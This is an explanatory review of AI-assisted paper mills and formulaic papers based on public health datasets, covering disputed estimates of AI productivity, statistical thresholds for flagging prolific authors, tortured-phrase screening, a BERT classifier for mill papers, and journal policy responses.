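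Many papers also used only part of the available data. Suchak and colleagues checked 14 papers about one inflammation score calculated from blood counts, and ten of them used fewer years than they could have. Two of the 14 linked the score to diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020, although the survey had diabetes data for 1999–2020. A team can have a good reason to leave out years, such as a change in laboratory equipment, but choosing which years to include also gives it extra chances of a significant result. The ten survey cycles from 1999 to 2018 contain 55 runs of consecutive cycles. These overlap, so they are not 55 independent tests, but they still give a team far more than one chance.

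### CDC WONDER and its long author lists

CDC WONDER is a public website with data on US deaths by cause, year, age, sex and region, along with other public health data. In *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues found 88 papers using it in 2021 and 1,223 in 2025. The average number of authors rose from two to eight, and one paper had 31. One person could do most of these analyses alone with free software, so eight authors are hard to justify.

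Collaborations with Pakistan and India also became more common. Before 2023, 0.7% of US authors on CDC WONDER papers had a co-author from India or Pakistan. Since then, 52.7% have had one from Pakistan and 13.2% one from India. Many papers list a large group of authors in Pakistan or India with one or a few in the United States or the United Kingdom. Maupin and colleagues suspect that some Western names are there to add prestige, though they accept that some collaborations may be genuine.

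They also read 40 papers chosen at random. All 40 used the same statistical method, divided the data in the same way, and used the same software, Joinpoint, which finds the years in which a trend changes. Their limitations sections were essentially identical, although the author lists were completely different. If fewer than 93% of the CDC WONDER papers had these features, the chance that all 40 papers in a random sample would have them is less than 5%.

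Some of this uniformity is innocent. Joinpoint comes from the US National Cancer Institute and is an obvious choice for anyone studying death rates, and the website offers the breakdowns by age, sex and region. The matching limitations sections are more suspicious, because researchers who work with death certificates have similar weaknesses to admit, but strangers don't usually describe them in the same words. Maupin and colleagues did not examine a comparison group of older papers, so it is unclear how much of the template is new. The template also can't separate bought papers from the rest if nearly every paper follows it, and a paper mill could hide the copying by having a chatbot reword each section.

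### New data, students and honest use of AI

A surge of papers can follow a release of new data, which plausibly explains part of the growth in UK Biobank papers. In 2023 UK Biobank released measurements of thousands of blood proteins, and the share of titles containing "plasma" rose from 0.3% in 2022 to 3.8% in 2025. New data doesn't explain the NHANES surge. The survey's 2021–2023 data came out only in September 2024, and the most common data period among the papers that Suchak and colleagues read was 2007–2018.

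Another source of growth is students and junior doctors who need publications, and they may not be buying papers. The clearest case is TriNetX, a company's platform on which staff at member hospitals and universities can analyse patient records by clicking through menus. Publications mentioning it rose from 33 in 2020 to nearly 2,700 in 2025, and passed 2,100 in less than half of 2026, according to figures relayed by IFP (2026), a research news site at New York University. Joelving (2026) reports in *Medical students are using a popular research tool* that most of the papers come from US medical schools, often with a doctor in training as lead author. Maupin and colleagues think that similar demand drives much of the CDC WONDER literature, and mention training courses led by senior researchers that end with a publication made from a template. Such a course would produce long author lists,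 identical methods and a Western name or two without anyone selling a paper, although some of the people listed might not deserve authorship.

Some of the growth may also come from honest researchers working faster with AI, but this seems unlikely to be the main cause, because 22 of the 31 datasets stayed within their forecasts and papers using The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large open collection of tumour data, fell by about 20%. The surges occurred mostly where one simple analysis can be repeated on thousands of combinations of variables, which suggests that AI speeds up this kind of paper much more than others. Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, say that AI agents can now produce a plausible new paper in 30 minutes, with no human choosing the question or interpreting the results. An ambitious individual can do that as easily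 as a paper mill, and Spick and colleagues concede that the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

The nine surges probably differ in their mix of causes. Trainees seem to account for most of the growth in TriNetX papers, while the papers from China could have come from mills, from hospital doctors who need publications for promotion, or from both. None of these studies traced papers to sellers, so it is unknown how many of the 11,577 excess papers came from mills.

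### Judging a single paper

The excess can't be assigned to particular papers. If about half of the 2025 papers from the nine datasets are above the forecast, the yearly counts can't identify which half, and a paper that contributes to the surge can still be honest and correct.

Formulaic titles are only a slight help in identifying fabricated papers. Papers using NHANES grew 2.4-fold between 2022 and 2025, so about 58% of the 2025 papers are growth since 2022. The share with "association" in the title rose from 26.2% to 41.4%. If the older kind of paper had continued unchanged, about 74% of the 2025 papers with that word would be growth. The word therefore raises the probability that a paper belongs to the surge from 58% to 74%, but belonging to the surge is itself only weak evidence of fabrication. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which sets widely used standards for rating medical evidence,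 advises people who compile reviews to treat formulaic titles as a warning sign. It also lists implausibly large effects, failure to register the study plan in advance, and failure to correct for multiple testing. These three are better grounds for doubt because they concern the study itself.

Fabrication may be rare in this literature. In *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, Richardson and Spick (2025) note that such papers often combine real data with appropriate methods and still mislead. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist in Grenoble, studied the surge in papers based on FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's collection of side-effect reports. One of them presented pulmonary hypertension as a side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe to treat that condition. Khouri told Retraction Watch that these papers are useless "but they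 are not fake", then added "Probably." By September 2025, journals had retracted only two FAERS papers, one of them because it listed a co-author without his consent.

A good paper can also look like the bad ones. An analysis of the same type found a possible link between the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer, which later studies confirmed and which led to changes in the drug's labelling. One author Retraction Watch named as a frequent contributor replied in the comments that the team had published seven FAERS papers in four years, the work of seven graduate students. That is a modest rate for a research group, and the surge is no reason to doubt the author's account.

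### Restrictions, and the next dataset

Journals cannot investigate thousands of papers one by one, so several have restricted the whole category instead. Since May 2025, the publisher Frontiers has required health-dataset studies to include confirmation of their results in independent data. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* stopped accepting uninvited FAERS studies of this kind in July 2025, after they made up nearly 60% of its papers in 2024. PLOS, a non-profit publisher, set common standards for the research question and the age of the dataset. According to Institut Pasteur's *Les éditeurs sévissent face aux réutilisations inappropriées de bases de données publiques* (2025), the changes at PLOS and Frontiers led to automatic rejection of the great majority of papers based on public databases.

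Requiring a finding to be confirmed in a second dataset removes most chance findings. The NHANES papers in the review by Suchak and colleagues covered 169 predictors and 138 conditions, or 23,322 possible pairs. If none of these pairs were related, about 1,170 would still be significant in one dataset, but only about 29 would be significant again, in the same direction, in another. Confirmation does not remove misleading links that exist in every dataset. For example, if poor people eat less fruit and are also more often depressed, vitamin C will appear to protect against depression in both datasets.

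The *Journal of Global Health* chose disclosure instead. Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, ask authors to list every co-author's papers of this kind from the previous three years and similar analyses by other groups, and to explain how they dealt with multiple testing, what is original in the study, and what chatbots contributed. The list of earlier papers should expose a team that produces them in bulk, but not a paper mill whose customers are new each time, and the editors acknowledge that the scheme assumes honest answers. They also warn against judging authors by their country, because open data lets researchers in poorer countries work with data they could never afford to collect, and blanket rejections hurt those researchers most.

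Others want to control how the data are used. Spick and colleagues recommend that owners approve each use and that researchers register their analysis beforehand. NCHS, the US agency that runs NHANES, has ruled out closing it. NCHS (2026) cites a law that makes federal data public by default, and leaves oversight of the papers to analysts and journals. Approval may not help much. Researchers already need an application, credentials or a licence for individual records in UK Biobank, FinnGen, CHARLS, MIMIC and TriNetX, yet papers using each of them surged, though summary genetic results from the first two are open to everyone. Papers using several fully open genetic datasets did not surge. The nine datasets with surges all seem to yield an easy paper from a simple analysis. Barnett and Spick expect that fraudsters could respond to a registration requirement by registering thousands of analyses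 in advance.

Maupin and colleagues suggest that restrictions on NHANES papers may have pushed mills towards CDC WONDER, but this is probably not the main reason for the surge. Most of the restrictions date from between May and September 2025, too late to account for most of the papers published that year, and the CDC WONDER authors work mainly in different countries from the NHANES authors. Spick and colleagues saw no obvious sign that people were abandoning one dataset as they took up another. So far the practice seems to have spread to more datasets rather than moved between them, but journals that reject papers on nine named datasets give mills a reason to use others.

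The forecasting method works only while producers concentrate on a few datasets. They have done so partly because using a new dataset requires understanding its variables, finding the right software and working out a template. AI agents can do most of that work. If the 11,577 excess papers of 2025 were spread evenly over 500 datasets, each would have about 23 extra papers, and few would have counts above their forecast intervals.

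## How AI raises ordinary output and blurs the baseline

Flags on prolific authors and on surging datasets both use output from before ChatGPT as the baseline. Both depend on the assumption that honest research takes time, which puts a practical limit on output. arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post before or without peer review), long relied on the same assumption. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, on arXiv's blog, Boboris (2026) explains that volunteer moderators held back people who submitted far more than the practical limit, but that this limit is now "up for debate". arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

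The doubling could also come from more people submitting papers, or from fabrication, so it doesn't prove that the ceiling has risen. Finding out whether AI makes honest researchers faster requires following individual authors.

### Do researchers who adopt AI publish more?

The best-known attempt is by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science and law). Since nobody records when a researcher starts using a chatbot, they inferred it from the text:

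1. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, which gave them typical word frequencies for human and for AI-written text.
2. They scored each later abstract by how closely its words matched the AI version.
3. They counted an author as an adopter from the first month in which one of the author's abstracts scored above a threshold.
4. They compared adopters' monthly output before and after that month with the output of similar authors who had no such abstract.

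Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% and 46.2%. One would expect this pattern if chatbots mainly save time on writing in English.

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that dating an author's adoption of AI from their first detected paper makes output appear to rise even if AI has no effect. Suppose an author posts a constant average of one paper a month, and a useless detector marks 30% of papers at random. By definition, the month before the first marked paper contains no marked papers. Busy months are more likely to contain one, so a month without any tends to be quiet. If papers arrive independently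 (a Poisson process), the average for that month is 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7 papers. Months after the first marked paper can contain marked papers, so their average is 1, and the author's output appears to have risen by 43%.

The false gain is 1/(1 − *p*) − 1, where *p* is the share of papers that the detector marks. Even a perfect detector wouldn't remove it, because *p* would then be the true share of AI-assisted papers.

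Renault and his co-authors simulated 100,000 authors over 30 months with no AI effect, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they dated adoption by the first marked paper, a standard test found a significant gain in 99.8% of cases. When they picked the dates at random, it found one in 4.9%, about as often as chance allows. They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis from public data and replaced the detector with rules that carry no information about AI use:

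| What marked a paper | Average apparent gain |
|---|---|
| AI-text detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| Random choice | 35% |
| AI-text detector, applied to 2020–2022, before ChatGPT | 12% |

*PNAS* has since published the comment, according to Université Paris-Saclay.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), the original team, replied in August in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the false gain exists but argue that it is too small to explain their result. The false gain depends on the share of papers marked, and most of the random tests had marked a larger share than the real detector did. When the team marked papers at random at the detector's rate, output after adoption was still about 13% higher with the detector than with the random marks, and 20% higher with a stricter detection threshold.

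They also tried designs that avoid the problem. One identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2022 with their output in the first half of 2024. Output rose by 17.3%, or by 25.1% with the stricter threshold, whereas the same comparison before ChatGPT showed no rise. This design has no control group, so it would also count anything else that raised output over those two years. A deliberately cautious design, which included future adopters in the control group, gave a rise of about 7%.

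The original team seems to be right that chatbot users write more papers, but its critics seem to be right that the gain is smaller than first reported. The first estimates of 36% to 60% were probably too high, and most of the corrected ones lie between 7% and 25%. None of them establishes that AI caused the gain, since researchers with many papers to write may be the most likely to use a chatbot. The differences between groups of authors are also doubtful. The false gain grows with the share of papers marked, so a group that uses chatbots more will appear to gain more even if chatbots don't make anyone faster.

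The link between AI use and output is weaker among researchers with federal grants in the United States. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, estimated AI use from the public abstracts of grants that started in 2023 and 2024. Among National Institutes of Health grants, those at the 75th percentile of AI use had about 5% more papers than those at the 25th, after adjusting for differences between investigators. Few of the extra papers were highly cited. Among National Science Foundation grants, the link was not significant.

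The 5% isn't directly comparable with the preprint estimates. It compares grants with more AI text in the abstract to grants with less, and someone who wrote the abstract unaided may still have used a chatbot for the papers. It also covers only the first year or two of each grant. Still, a small effect is plausible, because drafting papers with a chatbot doesn't speed up lab work such as raising mice.

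All these figures come from an early period. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite another estimate for individual authors, 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, and caution that such studies don't establish cause.

### Polished prose and thinner papers

AI also changes what an ordinary paper looks like. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each preprint's writing from the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of AI, but a lower chance among preprints with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication by a fixed date is a rough measure of quality. The dispute over adoption dates doesn't affect this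 result, because it compares papers rather than following authors over time.

Editors can no longer take sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work. AI use doesn't single out suspicious authors either, because it is common in biomedical papers, according to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

Honest papers may also become less thorough. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, model a researcher who first spends time finding out what a project is worth. The researcher then spends some days on work that every publishable paper needs, such as figures and formatting, and can spend more days improving the paper. Each extra day of improvement adds less than the last, so the researcher should stop when another day would add less than an average day's work. If AI shortens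 the required work, an average day becomes more productive, so the researcher stops improving each paper sooner and also publishes weaker projects that would once have been dropped.

For example, suppose that *s* and *a* are both 20 days, that all projects are equally valuable, and that every ten days of improvement closes 63% of the remaining gap to a paper's full potential. The best plan is then to spend 19 days on improvement, which gives about six papers a year at 86% of their potential. If AI cuts *a* to five days, the best plan is to spend 16 days on improvement, which gives about nine papers a year at 81%. Output rises by more than 40% without any dishonesty.

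The model has an exception when AI mainly speeds up the work of improving papers, in which case researchers develop each paper more thoroughly. The model is also theoretical and assumes that AI introduces no errors. But where it applies, honest researchers will publish more papers with less in each, which makes them harder to tell apart from people who produce formulaic papers.

### A break in arXiv's growth

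Contaldi (2026) looked for the effect of AI without a text detector. He counted monthly arXiv submissions and modelled them as steady percentage growth, adjusted for the time of year and the number of weekdays in each month. He then searched for dates when the growth rate changed, and accepted a change only if it improved the fit by more than the penalty for the added complexity.

He found two breaks after the pandemic. The first was in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and resulted from the growth of AI research within computer science. The second came between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released models that can work alone on long tasks. The number of papers outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's historical rate. From December 2025 to September 2026, it was 17% above that trend.

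| Field (without computer science papers, except in that row) | Above or below trend, Dec 2025–Sep 2026 | Growth, Jan–Sep 2025 | Growth, Jan–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +26.5% | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Statistics | +26.1% | 15.1% | 38.3% |
| Quantum physics | +17.7% | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Economics | +17.2% | 22.5% | 33.9% |
| Condensed matter physics | +12.3% | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Astrophysics | +8.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
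| Computer science | +5.5% | 23.9% | 33.0% |
| Quantitative biology | −12.0% | 19.7% | −3.4% |

The excess tends to be largest in fields where a researcher can produce a whole result at a desk. Particle physics is a partial test of this, because its theorists and experimenters share much of their culture. Growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% to 21.6%, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. But both were about 15% above trend, although the experimental trend was noisy.

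Submission growth outside computer science showed no break when chatbots arrived, which is further evidence against the largest productivity estimates. If half the authors had adopted chatbots by late 2025 and each had posted 36% more papers, submissions would have been 18% higher. That is nearly six extra percentage points of growth in each of three years, which should have been visible. If a fifth of authors had each posted 10% more, the total would have risen by only 2%, which would be easy to miss.

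Contaldi also counted authors in mathematics. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of papers rose from 3,945 to 8,203 and authors from 8,267 to 13,536. About two thirds of the growth in papers came from additional authors and 18% from higher output per author. The rest came from smaller teams, and the share of single-author papers rose from 29% to 37%.

A paper mill could also cause an influx of authors with one paper each, since its customers fit that description. But a mill that sells several places on each paper should produce longer author lists, so the trend towards single authors looks more like individuals working with AI than like mills. Submission counts can't settle this, and they can't be used to tell which papers involved AI or whether the papers are any good. Contaldi's attribution to AI rests on timing and on the pattern across fields, and another change affecting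 theoretical fields in early 2026 would look the same.

His own paper is an example of how quickly an honest analysis can now be done. Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent under his direction, gathered the data, ran the statistics and drafted the text in about 3.75 hours. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

In October 2026 arXiv began to limit each person to two submissions a month. Avasthi (2026) objects that this policy restores a ceiling that AI had lifted, and bases it on how much volunteer moderators can handle. Submissions still grew, reaching a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This makes sense if most of the extra papers come from people who post only one or two.

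### A fixed threshold on a moving baseline

A modest rise in ordinary output can cause a large rise in false alarms. Suppose honest authors average four papers a year, following a Poisson distribution, and an investigator flags anyone with 12 or more. About 0.09% of honest authors reach 12 by chance. If the average rises to six, about 2% do, which is 22 times as many. Even a 20% rise, to 4.8 papers, makes false alarms more than four times as common. The increases are this large because 12 is far out in the tail, where a small shift in the average changes the probabilities by the largest factor.

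Now add some fabricators. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 authors fabricate, and that they average 14 papers a year:

| Honest average | Threshold | Honest authors flagged | Fabricators flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 91 | 740 | 89% |
| 6 | 12 | 1,989 | 740 | 27% |
| 6 | 16 | 50 | 331 | 87% |

Raising the threshold to 16 makes the flags reliable again but misses two thirds of the fabricators. This example assumes that fabricators don't speed up. AI probably helps them too, which would make some of them easier to catch. But fabricators who know the threshold can stay just below it, and a higher threshold lets them publish more fake papers.

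Real output varies far more than a Poisson model predicts, because authors differ in their habits, fields and team sizes. In Contaldi's counts for mathematics, authors who posted anything in September 2026 averaged 1.27 papers that month. If they had all posted at the same underlying rate, the expected number with more than five papers would be about 0.5. The actual number was 53, although a few of these may each be several people who share a name.

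Suppose the average is again four papers a year, but the variance is 12 instead of the Poisson model's four. Under the negative binomial, a standard model for such data, about 3.9% of honest authors reach 12 papers. If the average rises to six and authors differ from each other by the same proportions as before, 12.7% do. False alarms grow 3.3-fold, compared with 22-fold in the Poisson case, but the absolute increase is larger, at about 8,800 per 100,000 honest authors compared with 1,900. An investigator should therefore set the threshold from the actual spread of output in a field, not from a formula based on the average.

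A single threshold also treats groups unfairly if AI helps some more than others. If chatbots save the most time for people who write in a second language, a rule based on old output rates will increasingly flag honest researchers in countries where English isn't the main language. The evidence for such a difference is uncertain because it comes from the disputed productivity estimates, but the possibility is a good reason to check whom the rule flags.

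### Re-estimating the baseline each year

The obvious remedy is to recalculate the baseline every year. Spick and colleagues fixed theirs at 2022, so the excess they found in health datasets includes any honest increase in output since then. Contaldi warns that publication counts in the affected fields after late 2025 are not comparable with earlier ones.

But an updated baseline also includes any growth in fabricated papers. If 2% of papers are fake, and honest and fake papers both increase by 40% a year, the fake share stays at 2% and nothing looks abnormal, even though there are 2.7 times as many fake papers after three years.

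Even fabrication that grows much faster than honest research can escape notice. Take a field with 98 honest papers and two fake ones. Honest papers grow by 10% a year and fake ones double. An investigator who expects each year's growth to match the previous year's would see this:

| Year | Honest | Fake | Total growth | Growth above expectation | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 2 | | | 2% |
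| 1 | 107.8 | 4 | 11.8% | 1.8 points | 3.6% |
| 2 | 118.6 | 8 | 13.2% | 1.4 points | 6.3% |
| 3 | 130.4 | 16 | 15.7% | 2.5 points | 10.9% |

arXiv's annual growth between 1997 and 2022 had a standard deviation of five percentage points, so surprises of this size would be unremarkable. Yet within three years more than a tenth of the papers are fake. A baseline frozen at 10% growth would show an excess of 10% by the third year, but it would show the same excess if honest researchers had sped up by that much.

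A threshold defined by rank has a similar weakness. Someone who flags the most prolific 1% of authors will always flag 1%, whether fabricators are rare or common.

Output counts alone can't distinguish an honest extra paper from a fake one. A comparison group that uses AI as much as everyone else but rarely fabricates would help, though such groups are hard to identify. Another option is to check a random sample of papers thoroughly every year, for instance by asking for the raw data, and to estimate the honest baseline from those that pass. This takes far more work than counting.

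### Mathematics: mass-produced and correct

In mathematics, a high output rate may soon be almost useless for judging whether the results are true. A proof contains no measurements to fabricate, and anyone with enough skill can check it from the text. If the author also writes it in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and the result doesn't depend on how many proofs the author produced that year.

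AI has made some new mathematical proofs cheap to produce. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that an internal model found ten new results for roughly 2,000 dollars of computing in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also wrote formal versions of the proofs. The computing cost of about 200 dollars per result is much less than the 788 dollars that paper mills typically ask for first authorship of an ordinary article. The estimate excludes the human work on the manuscripts and perhaps the failed attempts.

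In *A new type of paper mill*, Dolores-Cuenca (2026) describes how a business could exploit this. It would train one AI system to pick out important open questions and run other systems on thousands of them. Only a small percentage of attempts would need to succeed. The business would discard any proof that failed a formal check and sell the rest to mathematicians, who would submit them as their own. Some of the experts Dolores-Cuenca consulted thought this plausible within a few years.

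Such a mill would need the formal check, because AI proofs are not always right. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that mathematicians in the First Proof test graded answers by four AI systems to ten problems, and only seven problems received a passing answer from any system. Some open problems have a simpler check than a formal proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved problems for which a program can test any proposed solution directly.

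An investigator who flagged this mill's customers for fabrication would be wrong every time, because only the author's name would be false. An honest mathematician could still lose a job or a grant because of the false name, but output rate is a poor way to detect false authorship, since a mathematician who openly uses AI may publish far more than a customer who buys one theorem.

An AI-text detector wouldn't help, because the buyer can rewrite the paper. Dolores-Cuenca points out that journal peer review has no step to check whether the person submitting a proof bought it, or even knows what it contains.

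## Template reuse and other traces in text

A paper mill that builds many papers from the same text will repeat sentences, structure or analysis across papers whose authors claim to have worked independently. Investigators can search for this template reuse even when nobody's output rate looks unusual. The search depends on copying a paper being much less work than writing a new one, and chatbots have removed most of that difference.

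### Tortured phrases

Copying is risky for a mill because journals use software to check manuscripts for word sequences from published papers. Before chatbots, a cheap way to avoid detection was a paraphrasing tool that swapped words for synonyms. These tools also replaced words in technical terms, turning "signal to noise" into "flag to commotion", an example from *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024). The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and his colleagues named such substitutions "tortured phrases".

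A tortured phrase is strong evidence that somebody disguised copied text, because researchers learn a technical term as a unit. Someone with weak English may make mistakes in the sentence around "random forest" but is unlikely to call it an "arbitrary timberland". *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) likewise rules out non-native English as the source of these phrases. Tortured phrases are weaker evidence of invented data, since a plagiarist can copy the report of a real experiment.

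Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022), in *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*, describe a public website that finds such papers. It works as follows:

1. The site keeps a list of "fingerprints", which are phrases that should not occur in a sound paper. In October 2021 it had 276 tortured phrases.
2. A program regularly searches Dimensions, a database of research publications, for each fingerprint.
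3. The site lists every matching paper with the phrases it contains.
4. Volunteers read the papers and post their assessments on PubPeer.
5. Readers who notice new tortured phrases in these papers add them to the list.

By October 2021, searches for the tortured phrases had found 1,694 papers. The site also uses stock sentences as fingerprints. SCIgen, a program that produces meaningless computer science papers, builds its sentences from a fixed grammar, so wording such as "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done" recurs in its output. Searches for these sentences found another 264 papers.

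People have to check the papers that the screener lists. Volunteers had judged 744 of the 2,088 listed papers to be problematic, and nobody had yet assessed the rest. An article about tortured phrases also contains many of them, so someone has to read it to tell that it is legitimate. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) tested ways to find new phrases automatically. The best one found 87% of the tortured phrases, but 39% of the phrases it flagged were ordinary wording.

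A list of known tortured phrases also misses those nobody has noticed yet. Most known phrases come from science and engineering, so Clausse, Badalova and colleagues generated distorted abbreviations from two social science vocabularies and searched for them (*Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*, 2025). They found 32 problematic documents and added 121 fingerprints.

### A classifier trained on retracted cancer papers

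Many papers written from a template read normally on their own, and the only oddity is that hundreds of others use the same sentences with a different gene or tumour. A program can still learn to recognise such habits from examples. *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct* (Bless, Waldis and colleagues, 2025) compared retracted papers with highly cited ones from the same years and fields. The retracted papers repeated words more often, and those in computer science used vague phrases such as "becoming more and more" and "developed rapidly" more often.

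Scancar, Byrne and colleagues published the largest search of this kind, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, in the medical journal *BMJ* in January 2026. They trained BERT, a fairly small language model, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had tagged as mill products. The model scores each sentence by how closely it resembles mill text, and a paper's score is the average of its sentence scores.

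The model also needed an equal number of sound papers as controls. These are harder to find because nobody can be sure that an ordinary cancer paper is genuine, so the team chose papers that were unlikely to come from mills. About a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third from *Cell* and three other prestigious journals. Highly cited papers from Taiwan made up 28%, and papers that researchers in China had published in the same four journals made up 5%.

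On 551 papers held back from training, the classifier identified 239 of 276 mill papers (87% sensitivity) and correctly passed 263 of 275 controls (96% specificity). The team then tested it on 3,094 papers that image experts had listed as suspect and 3,100 new controls, where sensitivity was again 87% and specificity was 99%. The classifier flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024.

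The share of flagged papers that really come from mills depends on how many mill papers there are and on which specificity is right:

| Share of papers from mills | Specificity 96% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 70% | about 92% |
| 2% | about 30% | about 67% |

Scancar and colleagues give the figure of about 70% themselves. The bottom row applies to a journal that receives few mill papers. It can't describe cancer research as a whole if the measured accuracy is right, because with 2% mill papers the classifier would have flagged at most 6% of the literature. Solving for the share of mill papers, as Sabel and colleagues did for their points system, gives about 7% with the lower specificity and 10% with the higher.

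The higher specificity has some support. The classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, when mills were rare, so its false-alarm rate on those papers can't have been much above 1%. The rate could be higher on recent papers, because honest writing may have changed since then and honest researchers may have copied phrases from mill papers.

The main weakness is the controls, which included few unremarkable but honest studies from provincial hospitals. Journals need a classifier that can tell mill papers from studies like these. That may be harder than telling mill papers from papers in *Cell*.

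### Bias by country, and the flattening after 2022

The classifier flagged 36% of the cancer papers whose first author worked in China, 20% of those from Iran and 2% of those from the United States. Mills have many customers in China, so a large gap is plausible, but the classifier may also react to how Chinese researchers write or to the cancers they study.

Scancar and colleagues answer that 90% of the mill papers the classifier missed were Chinese, whereas a classifier biased against Chinese authors would presumably catch too many of their papers. This offers little reassurance. Chinese papers made up 47% of the test papers, and half of the test papers were controls, very few of them from China, so about nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese. Without bias, one would expect the same share among the missed papers. Bias would appear as false alarms on honest Chinese papers,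 and the test included hardly any of those.

Even a severe bias wouldn't explain the whole gap. If the classifier wrongly flagged 20% of genuine Chinese papers, 23% of Chinese cancer papers would still have to come from paper mills for 36% to be flagged in total. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share from mills would be 40%. The uncertainty matters most to individual authors, because at the 20% rate almost half of the flagged Chinese papers would be genuine.

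The number of flagged papers rose roughly exponentially until 2022, then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have begun to curb paper mills, that PubMed may not yet have listed all recent papers, or that mills may have moved to new templates once they had chatbots. Delays at PubMed would lower the number of flagged papers but not necessarily their share. The closure of the Hindawi journals fits the first explanation. The third is hard to rule out because the classifier was trained on retracted papers, and retraction takes time, so most of the templates in its training data date from before ChatGPT.

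Researchers could test whether the classifier still catches 87% of mill papers by running it on ones from 2024 that were identified by other means, such as through advertisements. Three journals already use the classifier on incoming manuscripts. Staff make every decision, and the journals don't tell authors about flags, so that mills can't adjust their templates.

### The same study in different words

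Template reuse is evidence of a common source only if rewording a paper takes effort. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, tested how much effort it now takes. They first looked for duplicates by subject instead of by wording. They searched PubMed for papers from January 2021 to July 2025 that used NHANES, the US health survey, and matched titles against 217 predictors and 162 health outcomes. They then read the titles and abstracts to find papers that linked the same predictor to the same outcome in the same population, with only small changes such as different survey years.

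They found 411 such papers, including 3 from 2021, 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. Six papers within one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. Groups had often submitted their versions at nearly the same time, and in 67 cases the same journal published the same pairing more than once.

It is less clear that anyone copied. The matching step produced 3,465 papers, and the two lists allow 35,154 pairs. If 3,465 independent teams each picked a pair at random, about 325 would pick one that another team had also picked. Real teams favour popular topics, so coincidences would be more common. The number of coincidences also grows roughly with the square of the number of papers, so a 17-fold rise in duplicates could follow from a much smaller rise in formulaic papers. Random choice is a much less likely explanation for groups of six, but they could come from a fashionable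 topic or from a mill that sells one study six times.

The second part of the study is better evidence of what a paper mill could do. Three of the researchers each took five or six published papers on one pairing and told a chatbot to write a new one that would avoid plagiarism detection. They changed the survey years and altered the numbers to match, so the results were invented. Each paper took about two hours, including time spent correcting the chatbot's mistakes by hand.

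The researchers ran the three papers through iThenticate, the plagiarism checker that many publishers use. The overlap with existing text was 26%, 19% and 14%. The largest overlap with any single source was 5%, right at the level above which they would have expected an editor to look. None of the papers contained a tortured phrase. This was a small pilot, but the researchers had made the test harder than necessary by choosing subjects on which several near-identical papers were already in print.

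A chatbot can also vary the argument. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), the finance professors Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov searched accounting data for signals that predict stock returns and kept 96 that passed a standard set of tests. They then had language models write three complete papers about each signal. The three versions gave the signal different names, offered different theories of why it worked, and cited supporting literature, some of which didn't exist. All three reported the same real statistics. An investigator could easily have connected the versions by comparing their results, but would have had little reason to do so from the wording alone.

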